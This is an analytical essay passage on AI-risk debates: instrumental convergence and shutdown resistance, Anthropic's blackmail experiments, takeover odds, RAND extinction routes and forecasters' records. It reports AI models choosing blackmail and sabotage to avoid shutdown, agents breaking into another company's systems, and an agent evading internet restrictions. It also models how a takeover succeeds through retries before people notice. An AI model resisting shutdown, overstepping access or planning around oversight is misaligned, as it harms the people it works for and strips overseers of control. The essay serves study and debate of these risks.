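Byrnes's argument against LeCun's design was instrumental convergence, which centers on the idea that power is useful for almost any purpose. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro and then Bostrom made it prominent. In the best-known version, Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who co-wrote the field's standard textbook, points out that a robot can't fetch the coffee if it has been switched off.

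Russell argues that a very simple mathematical model shows this. Suppose the robot's only reward is V, which it gets for delivering the coffee, and there is a probability p that a person will switch it off on the way. The robot also has a button that switches off the person.

| Robot's choice | Expected reward | Expected reward with a penalty c for harming the person |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the person alone | (1 − p) × V | (1 − p) × V |
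| Press the button | V | V − c |

Without the penalty, pressing the button is the better choice whenever p is above zero, even if the robot has no survival instinct and hates no one. With the penalty, the robot leaves the person alone as long as c is greater than p × V. If the coffee is worth 1 and the chance of a switch-off is 1%, a penalty of 0.02 is enough.

Most of the dispute is about that inequality. A skeptic can say that any competent engineer would make c large enough. But Byrnes's objection applies here too, since a robot that must not hurt people could still lock them out of the room that contains the switch. The penalty also has to grow with the value of the goal. If the robot's task is to run a company for fifty years and success is worth a million, the same 1% chance of a switch-off requires a penalty above 10,000.

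### An argument on Facebook

When LeCun posted the article on Facebook, several prominent researchers argued about it in the comments. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces the exchange. Elliot Olds, a commenter, began by saying that an AI told to make as much money as possible in the stock market would resist shutdown because shutdown would interfere with making money. Russell described the coffee robot and said nobody could address the point, because it was "a simple mathematical observation". Bengio then asked LeCun what he thought of it.

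LeCun had five replies.

| LeCun's reply | What it relies on |
|---|---|
| Once the coffee arrives, the robot has no reason to preserve itself | The goal is small and soon finished |
| Only very stupid designers would give a superintelligent machine open-ended goals without safeguards | Careful designers (control claim) |
| Designers could add new terms to the objective when the machine misbehaved | The machine lets them (control claim) |
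| Any machine is open to physical attack | Limits on its power (harm claim) |
| A second machine, specialized in stopping the first, would always win if it had similar computing power | The second machine stays loyal (control claim) |

Only the first reply is about the machine's goals. The others accept that those goals might be wrong and argue that people could deal with the problem. The first reply answers the coffee example well but the stock market example poorly. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) accepts that survival is useful to the robot only until the errand is done, but points out that systems with broader goals would have reasons to seek survival and resources on a much larger scale.

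Zador asked who had decided that switching off the human was the best solution. He argued that killing people is risky because they retaliate, and that a robot powerful enough to have nothing to fear could instead protect its off switch with an impenetrable force field. Russell answered that pressing the button was the best solution in the problem as he had defined it, and that a robot nobody could switch off was one of the things he was trying to prevent. Zador later compared the killer robot to someone who is asked for two numbers that add up to 4 and gives the valid but unnatural answer of 642 and −638.

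LeCun said that worrying about machines without safeguards was like worrying about cars without brakes, because no one would build either. Russell replied that people built such machines all the time, citing social media systems that maximized clicks. LeCun, who worked for Facebook, said the company had stopped maximizing clicks several years earlier. Russell said this supported his point, because Facebook had given the wrong objective to a system that reached billions of people and had to change it afterwards. LeCun found this unremarkable because, in his view, companies correct bad side effects when they notice them.

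LeCun then claimed that existential threats "have to be explicitly designed as such". Russell asked whether anyone had designed climate change, and described fossil fuel companies as powerful maximizers of a fixed objective, profit, that had outwitted the rest of humanity.

LeCun also argued from the state of the technology, writing that "essentially no AI system today is autonomous". He said that engineers trained systems in advance to optimize an objective, and that the systems then did their task without regard to the objective, so they had no way to stray from it. Until somebody had the beginnings of a design for an autonomous and reasonably intelligent machine, he said, he and the others in the debate were "arguing about the sex of angels".

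Bengio thought the question depended on whether people could fix the mismatch between a machine's objective and human values. He wasn't sure they could, but he thought it reasonable to hope so. He suggested that LeCun and Zador would be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of success, but that Russell would not be when the stakes were existential.

Nobody conceded, but the disagreement narrowed. LeCun suggested everyone could accept that designers can't foresee all the results of a fixed set of incentives, so they must be able to change a machine's objective and must do so whenever bad effects appear. He thought they still disagreed about the risk of accidentally building a system powerful enough to threaten humanity, with an objective nobody could modify. In his last comment, Bengio said that as machines and organizations become more powerful, they can more easily exploit a badly written objective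 and the mistakes do more damage, which leaves little time to react.

The exchange started with what machines would want and ended with whether people could correct them in time. Instrumental convergence applies directly to this second issue, the control claim. An agent that cares only about coffee has a reason to stop anyone from making it care about tea, because it would then fetch less coffee. Such an agent would resist LeCun's main safeguard, changing the objective.

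### How much power, and for which goals

Russell's example proves less than it seems to. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that people tend to run together:

1. Power would help an agent achieve most of the goals it might have.
2. Intelligent agents are therefore likely to pursue power.
3. They are likely to pursue so much of it that, if they succeeded, humanity would be permanently disempowered.

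The case for existential risk needs the third claim, but most of the arguments support the first. Thorstad says money would help with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. Few people who want money want to rule the world. An AI that put slightly too much value on people drinking green tea would be misaligned, but it would be unlikely to overthrow anyone to promote tea drinking. In the coffee model, Thorstad asks why we should expect c to be so small compared with p × V.

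In 2021, Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to answer such doubts with a theorem showing, roughly, that keeping options open is useful for most possible goals. Suppose an agent will end up in one state if it is switched off, but can choose among nine others if it stays on. If its preferences are random, there is a 90% chance that its favorite state is one of the nine, so it will usually prefer to stay on. Thorstad argues that theorems like this don't establish the third claim. Developers also don't choose goals at random, although they can fail to give a system the goals they intend.

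In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) models an agent that follows a tree of choices and chance events, and asks which choices we could expect it to make without knowing its final goals. He finds some truth in instrumental convergence, but also that it often predicts little. For example, whether an agent would gain more power by taking over a bank or a hospital may depend on its goals, so we can't predict which it will choose without knowing them.

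The prediction becomes stronger, Tarsney argues, for an agent with a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power, because that would serve almost any goal. This is awkward for skeptics. It means that the good behavior of weak systems, for which total power is out of reach, is limited evidence about strong ones. Progress makes the argument more relevant even though it adds nothing to the logic. (Tarsney doesn't endorse the whole case for catastrophe, and thinks it unclear whether training undesirable tendencies out of AI will be hard.)

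### Does the claim need AI to stay weak?

Failed forecasts about LLMs don't weaken the argument from evolution, since it would apply equally to a machine a thousand times smarter than us. But the argument depends on how people build AI. Companies have built systems that start by imitating billions of pages of human writing, whereas in 2019 it was natural to picture an intelligent machine as a blank mind to which engineers would add a goal. LeCun's objective-driven AI would learn mostly from video and might pick up fewer human habits, but it would plan its actions to meet an objective, as the coffee robot does.

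Other reasons for calm about AI's goals are capability forecasts. Skeptics often say that LLMs only predict text, so they can't plan or pursue anything. LeCun gave a reason of this kind in 2019 when he said that no AI system was autonomous. That was fair at the time, but developers have since turned LLMs into agents.

METR has found that such agents can finish software tasks that would take a skilled person hours. To do this, an agent has to remember its aim, break it into steps and recover when a step fails, which it could not do by producing plausible sentences without regard to a goal. It is debatable whether this is planning in the full human sense, but a system that does it well enough can also work out that being shut down would prevent it from finishing.

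This removes one reason for thinking that the agent couldn't act on a wish for power, but it doesn't give the agent that wish. Kaplan seems to see the difference. In *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan* (Lehmann, 2026), he compares chatbots to a dog that can bark but can't bite, and treats AI agents differently. He still calls the idea that machines will rise up and wipe out humanity "complete and absolute nonsense", and worries about agents mainly because of cybersecurity and product liability.

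Pinker's 2019 essay gives both kinds of reason. Besides the argument about motivation, he wrote that AI systems were nowhere near general intelligence and could solve only problems that needed no "stepwise, hierarchical, or abstract reasoning". That part is out of date. He also observed that no AI program had "made a move toward taking over the lab". This is still true, though barely, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face seem to have been trying to find out how their test worked, not to take control of anything. But they broke into another company's computers to achieve a minor goal, which is the pattern Russell described.

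### The models that chose blackmail

The most discussed experiment on the question is *Agentic Misalignment*, which Anthropic released in June 2025. It placed models from several companies in fictional scenarios where they could act on their own as agents. Typically, a model had a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it or to avoid shutdown. In the most famous scenario, it could blackmail an engineer to prevent its shutdown. In others, it could leak company secrets or do something worse. Nobody had trained the models to value their own survival for its own sake.

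Fortune (2025) reported that leading models, which would normally refuse harmful requests, sometimes chose blackmail or corporate espionage when they couldn't reach their goals ethically. The researchers said that the consistency across companies pointed to "a more fundamental risk" than a quirk in any one company's methods. The rates varied widely. Anthropic says that among earlier models, Claude Opus 4 had the highest blackmail rate, at up to 96%.

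The obvious objection is that the scenarios were contrived. Anthropic itself stressed that its tests had limited the models' choices to force a decision. Real employees facing shutdown or dismissal can usually complain, negotiate or do nothing, so we can infer almost nothing from the 96% figure about how often an AI at work would act against people. The figure does count against the strongest form of the goal claim, that an AI would never have a motive to act against people unless somebody gave it one.

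*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) more broadly criticizes research into AI "scheming", the covert pursuit of aims that people didn't intend. It compares the field with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language, and warns that researchers studying such an exciting question are prone to motivated reasoning. It doesn't claim that scheming is impossible or even unlikely in future models.

Anthropic later investigated why its models had behaved this way. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, considered whether training had accidentally rewarded the behavior, but concluded that the main cause was that Claude 4's safety training had consisted almost entirely of conversations, with hardly any examples of an AI using tools to act. They think the model in the blackmail scenario treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and acted like the AIs in the many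 stories in its training data.

One of their results supports this. In a scenario about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. If the model had been reasoning like the coffee robot, the name shouldn't have mattered, because sabotage would be equally useful under any name. The experiment therefore seems to be better evidence of imitation than of instrumental convergence.

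This evidence only partly supports skeptics. It fits Pinker's view that goals are separate from intelligence and that AI doesn't acquire a will to power just by getting smarter. But it weakens the argument from evolution, since the models seem to have learned the behavior from people. It would also matter little to a blackmail victim whether the AI meant it or was playing a part.

The team then tested ways to remove the behavior. The first three rows of this table are averages over tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime, and the last row covers only blackmail.

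| Model | Rate of misbehavior |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22% |
| The same model after training on examples of AIs resisting similar temptations | 15% |
| The same model after training on examples that also showed good reasons for resisting | About 3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 and later Claude models, according to Anthropic | 0% |

Kutasov and colleagues got the same improvement from a far smaller set of conversations in which the AI advised a user facing an ethical dilemma. Training on good advice changed how the model acted, which suggests it learned something more general than how to pass one test.

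These results partly answer Thorstad and partly support him. He asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumors to cure cancer faster, and took its refusal as a sign that language models understand that goals have limits. But Claude 4 could also say the right things in conversation, and it still chose blackmail when it could act. A model's answers to ethical questions are therefore weak evidence of how it will act as an agent. However, Claude's conduct improved quickly once Anthropic trained for it, so Thorstad may be right that extreme misalignment isn't the natural result of training.

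The score of zero deserves some caution because Anthropic is grading its own models on a famous test, and newer models' training data may include descriptions of it. Kutasov and colleagues report that Claude Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate fell close to zero after direct training on similar scenarios, but that it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, found that newer models from several companies still sometimes acted against their instructions in other simulations, though most of them did so openly. They warn that they were searching for failures, and that a model may behave differently if it suspects a test.

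### Evidence against each side

Because the experiment ruled out the ethical options, skeptics could dismiss it fairly easily. They would find it harder to dismiss an agent in ordinary use that had an easy, honest way to do its job and still copied itself to another computer or hid money so that nobody could stop it. A single case might be a fluke, but repeated cases in models from different companies, even after good safety training, would seriously weaken the claim that intelligence brings no drive for power, whatever the reason for the behavior.

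The worried side should also say what would count against its view. Years of agents doing long jobs with real money and broad goals, and accepting shutdown without resistance, should lower anyone's estimate of the danger. It's fair to answer that a clever AI would behave well until it was strong enough to win, and Tarsney's result gives this some support. But if no amount of good behavior could reassure someone, they can't claim that bad behavior in a contrived test confirms their fears.

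A more direct test would give models of increasing ability, before any safety training, the same long task and a visible off switch. If the stronger models interfered with the switch more often, Pinker, Zador and LeCun would have to explain why intelligence seemed to bring a drive for power. If the rate stayed flat, Russell's robot example would begin to look like a description of ideal optimizers and not of the machines companies build.

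## The claim that a capable system still could not destroy humanity

The harm claim is that even if an AI wanted power and nobody managed to correct it, it couldn't win, or at least couldn't win so completely that humanity died out or lost control for good. This claim lets skeptics concede the most, because they can make it while accepting that very capable AI is coming, that it will turn against people and that nobody will manage to rein it in. Evidence that AI is improving shouldn't weaken an argument that already assumes a superhuman opponent. Some versions of the claim do assume this, but others contain capability forecasts of their own.

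### Marcus's missing route

Marcus made this argument in his post of 10 September, after Coxon told the television presenter Anderson Cooper that the human species might not be here in five years. Marcus argues that even if superintelligent machines were trying to take over and nobody could unplug them, somebody would still have to explain how this leads to "the complete annihilation of the human species". He says he has never seen anyone in the worried camp do so "with nuance and sophistication". He had the same complaint in 2023, when CGTN reported his view that "the scenarios are not that concrete".

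The best attempt Marcus knows of is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) by Yudkowsky and Soares, which he reviewed in the *Times Literary Supplement*. Zvi, who admired the book, quoted the review at length in *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and complained that Marcus had overstated the book's argument.

| The book's argument, according to Marcus | The book's argument, according to Zvi |
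|---|---|
| Superintelligence will inevitably come and will be smarter than us | Superintelligence is a real possibility and could come soon |
| Any AI smarter than humans will inevitably seek to eliminate them all | A superintelligence built with anything like current methods will pursue some goal in ways that probably leave no room for people |
| Humans can do nothing to stop this except not build it | If the builders got it wrong, it will be too late to stop it |

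Marcus accepts that superintelligence is coming but thinks the book's other premises are much shakier than the book claims. He argues that existing AI systems have shown no malice and that people would fight back in a war. He quotes the Prussian general Helmuth von Moltke's saying that no plan survives contact with the enemy. An AI's opening attack might fail, and people would then know what they were facing.

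Zvi replies that an AI wouldn't need malice to endanger people, just as people endangered orangutans without it. He expects the AI to win, but says the case against building it doesn't depend on that being certain. His argument is stronger on this point. Marcus's version of that case relies on the word "inevitably", so one plausible way for people to win refutes it. Showing that the risk is small takes much more. Someone who thinks people would beat a hostile superintelligence two times in three can reject Marcus's version and still expect a one in three chance of losing.

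Marcus doesn't claim the risk is small. His review agreed with the book that nobody can rule out AI going rogue, that making machines behave acceptably is still an unsolved problem, and that superintelligence might come relatively soon and could be dangerous. His advice in *If Anyone Builds It, Does Everybody Die?* was "Don't panic. Don't dismiss." In *AI risk ≠ AGI risk* he urged people to treat LLMs as a dress rehearsal for future technology that might be harder to control.

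### Long odds and second attempts

Marcus also accuses the book of a statistical mistake. In its story, an AI decides to build biological weapons and blackmails whoever stands in its way. Everyone gives in, and the authorities somehow never notice. Anyone who strings together enough improbable events, he writes, will "wind up with really long odds". Zvi answers that the AI in the story tries several things, keeps backup plans and expects many of its moves to fail, so it doesn't depend on a single chain of events.

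Suppose, to illustrate the difference with invented numbers, that a takeover requires five steps and each attempt at a step has a 30% chance of success.

| What happens when an attempt fails | Chance of completing one step | Chance of completing all five |
|---|---|---|
| The whole plan collapses | 30% | 0.2% |
| The AI tries again, up to three times per step, and nobody reacts | 66% | 12% |
| The AI tries again, up to three times per step, but each failure carries a 50% chance that people notice and stop it | 44% | 1.7% |

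Marcus is right about the odds if one failure ends the plan. Second attempts make the AI's chances 50 times better if nobody reacts, but only about 7 times better if people catch and stop it after half of its failures. So the argument about long odds depends on how often people notice a failed attempt and whether they can then stop the AI.

In *This Cybersecurity Expert Is Confident That Humanity Will SURVIVE*, a 2026 debate with the podcast host Liron Shapira, the cybersecurity entrepreneur Zack Korman said that humanity could "easily, trivially defeat a country of Einsteins in a data center". He expects AI to do damage short of extinction, and he expects that damage to give people an opportunity to stop it. Shapira changed the hypothetical to a billion minds running at ten times human speed, and said he couldn't see anyone at the AI companies with a big red button to press. Korman suggested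 that the president could order drone strikes.

The Hugging Face break-in offers some evidence for both men's positions. The agents attacked between 11 and 13 July 2026. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), the company found on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, and moved to contain them. People noticed and reacted, as Korman would expect, but they took a week to find out whose agents these were, and a more dangerous attacker could have used that week to do more harm.

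### Predicting the winner without the moves

Many people who worry about AI risk think Marcus is asking for something unnecessary, an account of exactly how a system would destroy humanity. A beginner playing a chess grandmaster can predict who will win without being able to predict the moves. A beginner who could predict the grandmaster's moves would be a grandmaster too.

Board games also show how fast a gap in skill can open. In Go, AI went within about a year from never having won a match against even the weakest human professionals to never losing one against the best, according to *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), a statement of the extinction case from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

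The reply is partly right, because we can often predict who will win a contest without predicting how. People who make it therefore don't have to defend one particular story about blackmail and viruses. But chess players start with the same pieces, so the result depends almost entirely on skill. A grandmaster who starts without a queen or rooks will probably lose to a competent club player. An AI that turned against humanity would likewise start with very few resources, since people own the power stations, the armies and the buildings that house its computers.

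It is still unclear how much skill would make up for such a handicap, and how much access people will have given AI systems by then. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) treats whether a misaligned AI would win as an open question, and the chess comparison doesn't settle it. But AI progress does affect the answer, because companies give systems more access as the systems become more useful, so the handicap is likely to shrink as the skill grows.

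### RAND looks for a route

Vermeer and two colleagues at RAND took Marcus's question literally and looked for a way AI could cause human extinction. In *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (May 2025), they examined only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try. Vermeer explained in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that they began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. They supposed that people were too adaptable, numerous and widely scattered. They then tried to disprove this hypothesis using dangers that people often call existential.

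| Means | Finding | Main obstacle for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | Even launching all of the world's 12,000 or so warheads would probably leave survivors | Too few warheads to hit everyone or to ruin all farmland |
| Pathogens | A plausible extinction threat | Communities would isolate themselves |
| Climate change | Ordinary warming would not kill everyone, but a huge release of much stronger greenhouse gases could | Producing enough of them without anyone stopping it |

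Extinction is hard mainly because there are so many people. A disease that killed 99.99% of the world's 8 billion would leave about 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand might be enough for the species to recover. To leave only 4,000 survivors, a disease would have to kill all but one person in every 2 million, including people on remote islands and in polar research stations. Writers who quickly conclude that everyone would die if an AI won rarely discuss such figures.

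Still, the researchers didn't confirm their hypothesis, because they couldn't rule out either pathogens or the stronger gases. They concluded that an AI would need all of the following:

- An objective of causing extinction.
- Control of the physical systems that create the threat, such as weapons or chemical plants.
- The ability to persuade people to help, and to hide what it was doing for long enough.
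- The ability to keep going without people once society had begun to collapse.

A skeptic who finds this list reassuring is again relying on the goal claim for the objective and on the control claim for the weapons and chemical plants. Persuasion and survival without people are capabilities, so anyone who counts on AI never having them is making a forecast. Survival without people would take robots far better than today's, and forecasts of slow progress in robotics have been fairly accurate so far. A forecast that AI will never be persuasive enough seems less likely to be right.

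The study's method also limits what it can show. The team examined only known dangers, not weapons that a superhuman scientist might invent. They assumed a deliberate campaign of extermination, whereas the indifferent AI that Zvi describes might simply take over the land and energy that people live on. Most importantly, the team counted only the death of the whole species, so a catastrophe that killed nine-tenths of humanity and left the rest under the rule of machines would not count. ConsumerAffairs' *RAND Scientist* reports that Vermeer opposes shutting down AI research but wants stronger safety measures and better planning for risk.

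### Capability and power

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give a more general reason to doubt that a highly capable AI would end up in charge. They argue that people should think of AI as they think of electricity or the internet, which changed the world but remained tools. Their argument doesn't depend on AI progress stalling, since they describe a future with advanced AI in which much of people's work consists of supervising it.

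Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish capability, or what a system can do, from power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. A mediocre official who controls a dam has more power over the valley below than a brilliant hydrologist who doesn't. On this view, an AI gains power mainly when people deploy it somewhere that matters, and they do that slowly. Electricity took decades to transform manufacturing because owners had to redesign their factories around it. People would also be gaining power from AI, so a rebellious system would face opponents with powerful AI tools.

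This argument is better than pointing out that AI has no hands, because it explains why beating everyone at mathematics does not bring a system any closer to ruling anyone. But it relies on people continuing to withhold power from systems they have no good reason to trust, and Zvi thinks they won't. He reports that several readers found it absurd how hard the AI in the book has to work to take over, since in real life people would probably put it in charge without being pushed.

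The distinction between capability and power also blurs for certain skills. Nobody gave OpenAI's agents access to Hugging Face's computers; they got in because they were good at hacking. Similarly, a persuasive system can acquire influence that nobody meant to give it. A skeptic who relies on the distinction therefore has particular reason to track how good AI becomes at such skills.

### Forecasts about persuasion and prediction

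Narayanan and Kapoor think that chance limits performance at some tasks, and that trained people are already close to the limit. They predicted that AI would not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at persuading people "to act against their own self-interest" or at forecasting geopolitical events, especially when the humans forecast in teams with simple automated tools.

In a June 2026 preprint from the UK's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. This refutes the loose version of the forecast, that AI won't clearly beat trained people at persuasion, but not its exact wording, because giving to charity isn't plainly against anyone's interest.

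Narayanan and Kapoor had already answered results of this kind in their essay. They discussed an earlier study in which AI tried to persuade people to give a £20 bonus to charity, and objected that people often give to charity voluntarily. They argued that such tests don't necessarily show whether AI could persuade anyone to do something dangerous. They made this point a year before Hackenburg's preprint, so they did not invent the qualification to save the forecast from its results.

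With the qualification, the forecast holds but is less reassuring. An AI that needed human help would rarely have to persuade people to act against their own interests. It could pay them, flatter them or lie about the purpose of the job. A warehouse manager who ships a crate for a customer with false papers thinks she is doing her job. The condition on RAND's list is that the AI can get people to help, and ordinary persuasion, at which AI now beats professionals, would largely meet it.

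The forecast about prediction is easier to score. Researchers commonly use the Brier score, the average squared gap between the probability that a forecaster gave and what happened:

Brier score = average of (p − o)²

Here p is the forecast probability, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25.

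In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute published results from its test ForecastBench in *How well can large language models predict the future?* The best LLM scored 0.101 and superforecasters scored 0.081, where lower scores are better. Extending the trend, the institute expected LLMs to match superforecasters around November 2026, with a plausible range from December 2025 to January 2028. *British AI startup beats humans in international forecasting competition* in *The Guardian* (2025) reported that ManticAI's system came eighth in that summer's Metaculus Cup, a tournament for predicting news events.

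These results give Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast some support, since the best people were still ahead, but they are from 2025 and newer models are considerably stronger. LLMs could match the superforecasters without refuting the forecast, because if people are near the limit, LLMs should catch up and then improve only slowly. If LLMs pass the best human teams and keep pulling ahead, people were not near the limit.

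If both forecasts failed completely, a system with no authority still couldn't act on its excellent predictions, so the distinction between capability and power would survive. But Narayanan and Kapoor would lose some of their grounds for expecting people to stay in charge. If an AI predicted events much better than any adviser and made its case more persuasively, ministers and managers would have good reasons to follow its advice. If everyone followed it, the system would have power whatever its official role.

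### Losing control without dying out

Ministers who always followed an AI's advice could lose control of a country without anyone being hurt. The skeptics' arguments about harm are much weaker against the risk of a lasting loss of control than against the risk of extinction.

Scattered populations are hard to exterminate but easier to rule. In 1532 Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor with fewer than 200 men. The conquest that followed took decades and depended heavily on disease, a civil war and local allies, but the Spanish never had to reach every farm in the Andes. RAND's point about the size and spread of the human population is a reason to think the species would survive, but it doesn't show that the survivors would be free.

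Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* argues that an AI that had taken control would not need to hurry. The isolated communities Vermeer describes would be a serious obstacle to a sudden attack, but they may not protect the species from an AI with centuries to find them. The group adds that past genocides needed little technology once the killers had control. This reply assumes the AI has already taken control, so it doesn't answer Marcus's doubts about how it would do so. But it shows that most of the difficulty in RAND's study comes from requiring the killing to happen while people can still resist.

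Pizarro had local allies, and an AI might have human ones, but Marcus's picture of a war between humans and machines assumes that all humans would be on one side. In October 2026 Musk wrote on X that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be a great success for "a biological bootloader" (Torres 2026, *Would the Singularity Foment War?*). A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer's main system. Many readers took this to mean that AI should replace humanity, and Marcus himself called it terrifying, though Musk may have meant something milder. Whatever he meant, an AI could take over much more easily if some rich and powerful people wanted it to.

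Not everyone who worries about AI expects extinction. In *More Was Possible*, a review of the Yudkowsky and Soares book, Collier observes that safety advocates largely agree about the danger of a takeover but agree less about extinction. The superforecasters were also much less sure than Carlsmith that a takeover would be an existential catastrophe. A skeptic who argues that life under competent machines might be tolerable concedes that the machines might take over.

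The claim that a capable system could not destroy humanity is hardest to defend when the scenario involves no attack. Imagining the Digital Future's *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* quotes a co-author of the paper "Gradual Disempowerment". He expects that AI could disempower humanity and drive it extinct, either quickly through a rogue system or gradually, and thinks such an outcome could be more likely than not. In the gradual case, companies, governments and armies replace people with AI because it is cheaper and better. Eventually these institutions no longer need people and stop answering to them.

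RAND's figures and Marcus's objection about war do not apply here, because there is no opening attack to survive. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument does apply, since it is about what institutions choose to hand over to AI, but it depends on institutions resisting the incentive to hand over more. Slow adoption would give people more time to notice the problem, but it could also make each step seem too small to oppose.

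Korman said that to change his mind, Shapira would have to show him that AI could make life worse in a way that people couldn't reverse, so that they would have to follow the curve "down to the very bottom". That is a reasonable request, and events can provide evidence either way. OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models in September 2026 after an agent got around its internet restrictions, so one company could still stop, even though stopping had drawbacks for it. It would be a worse sign if a hospital system or an army found that its AI was making serious mistakes and kept using it because nobody remembered how to do the work.

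## Whether a poor forecasting record should lower trust in a risk judgement

Pinker and Alexander have each held the other side's bad forecasts against it. Alexander listed what Pinker had expected of the GPT models, and Pinker pointed out how many weeks were left until 2027. Pinker's bad forecasts may be a reason to trust him less about AI, but they don't show that his arguments are weak.

Anyone can examine Pinker's claim that a system has to observe and experiment to learn about the world, and his bad guess about GPT-4 doesn't affect the strength of that claim. A proof can likewise be correct even if its author forecasts badly.

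Most people who hear that Hinton puts the risk at 10% to 20%, or that LeCun puts it near zero, will not work through instrumental convergence or the design of a world model. They are trusting the speaker as they would trust a doctor, so it is reasonable to ask how often that person has been right.

Few readers check every part of an argument, so a forecaster's record matters a little even when the argument is available. LeCun's case for objective-driven AI, for example, includes the premise that engineers will find the right constraints. A reader can follow every step and still have to rely on his judgment for that premise. But his failed forecasts don't clearly count against it, because he underestimated what engineers could get out of LLMs, and the premise is optimistic about engineers.

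### What it costs to stop trusting one adviser

Suppose a reader who can't judge the arguments asks three advisers for the risk of existential catastrophe, and they answer 0.1%, 1% and 10%. The reader averages the answers, then learns that one adviser has a terrible forecasting record and drops that answer. The effect on the average depends on which answer is dropped and how the reader averages.

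| Whose answers the reader keeps | Ordinary average | Geometric average |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 3.7% | 1% |
| The 1% and 10% advisers | 5.5% | 3.2% |
| The 0.1% and 1% advisers | 0.55% | 0.32% |

(A geometric average multiplies the numbers and takes a root, so going from 0.1% to 1% counts as much as going from 1% to 10%.)

With an ordinary average, discrediting the calm adviser raises the estimate by half, while discrediting the worried one divides it by nearly seven. With a geometric average, either one changes the estimate by a factor of about three. There is no agreed way to combine such numbers, but under both methods, discrediting the worried adviser changes the estimate at least as much as discrediting the calm one. Critics who focus on the skeptics' mistakes are neglecting the records of worried forecasters, which matter at least as much.

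### When a record is fair evidence

A record is a fair guide to whom to trust under roughly four conditions.

| Condition | Fair use | Unfair use |
|---|---|---|
| Similar subject | Asking whether someone who expects AI to resist control has predicted AI behavior well before | Holding a bad election forecast against them |
| Clear forecasts | Grading an outcome and a date that a stranger could check | Treating a gloomy metaphor as a dated prediction |
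| Complete selection | Grading everything on a list published in advance | Quoting the three worst remarks from twenty years of posts |
| Comparison with rivals | Asking who did better on the same question | Disqualifying someone for a miss that everybody shared |

The skeptics' failed forecasts about deep learning do worst on similarity of subject, because forecasting test scores is very different from forecasting extinction. Nobody has a record of forecasting extinction, and the nearest substitutes are forecasts about how AI systems behave when they have some freedom, how companies respond to warnings, and how fast institutions hand over decisions. By that standard, Pinker's admission that he hadn't foreseen the recklessness of AI companies should lower trust in him more than anything he said about chatbots and arithmetic.

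The most common mistake in judging a skeptic's forecasting record is to rely on an unrepresentative selection of forecasts. For every skeptic except Brooks, we mostly know the remarks that opponents chose to repeat. Brooks published his list of predictions in advance and grades all of it.

### Hinton and the radiologists

Skeptics like to quote Hinton, who told an audience in Toronto in 2016 that people should "stop training radiologists now" because deep learning would obviously do better than radiologists within five years, or perhaps ten. Ten years later, hospitals still train radiologists and struggle to hire enough of them. In 2025 Hinton told *The New York Times* that he had spoken too broadly, that he had meant only the reading of images, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

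Unlike most forecasts in this dispute, Hinton's had a date. He was fairly right about what neural networks would learn to do with scans, but wrong about how much of a radiologist's job is other work and how slowly hospitals change. Narayanan and Kapoor emphasize this gap between capability and deployment. The mistake is a reason to trust Hinton somewhat less about how soon machines will replace people at work, and so perhaps about how soon they could run a country without us. It is little evidence about whether a machine smarter than people would obey them.

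Hinton's failed forecast is also only one remark, and it is famous because it failed. He made a much larger bet on the future of AI by working on neural networks for decades when most of his field considered them a dead end, and he was right.

### Garfinkel on Yudkowsky

In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022), the AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel used Yudkowsky's forecasting record to argue that people shouldn't give his near-certainty of doom more weight than the view of anyone else who is smart and has thought about the subject for a long time. Garfinkel shares some of Yudkowsky's worry, and put the risk from misaligned AI this century at a low-to-mid single-digit percentage.

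He gave several examples. In 1999, aged about 20, Yudkowsky expected nanotechnology, the building of machines atom by atom, by 2010, and thought it would destroy humanity by default. In 2001 he expected his own small team to build an AI that would pass human level between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010. In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, he pictured a few programmers in a basement having a key insight and, without much computing power, writing a program that improved itself and soon transformed the economy. Companies have instead built today's systems with enormous amounts of computing power and data, which is closer to what Hanson had stressed.

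These examples are more similar to the risk judgement they are meant to discredit than any used against Pinker. Yudkowsky forecast that a new technology, nanotechnology, would kill everyone within about a decade, and his view of AI takes the same form. It is fair to ask him what he now does differently.

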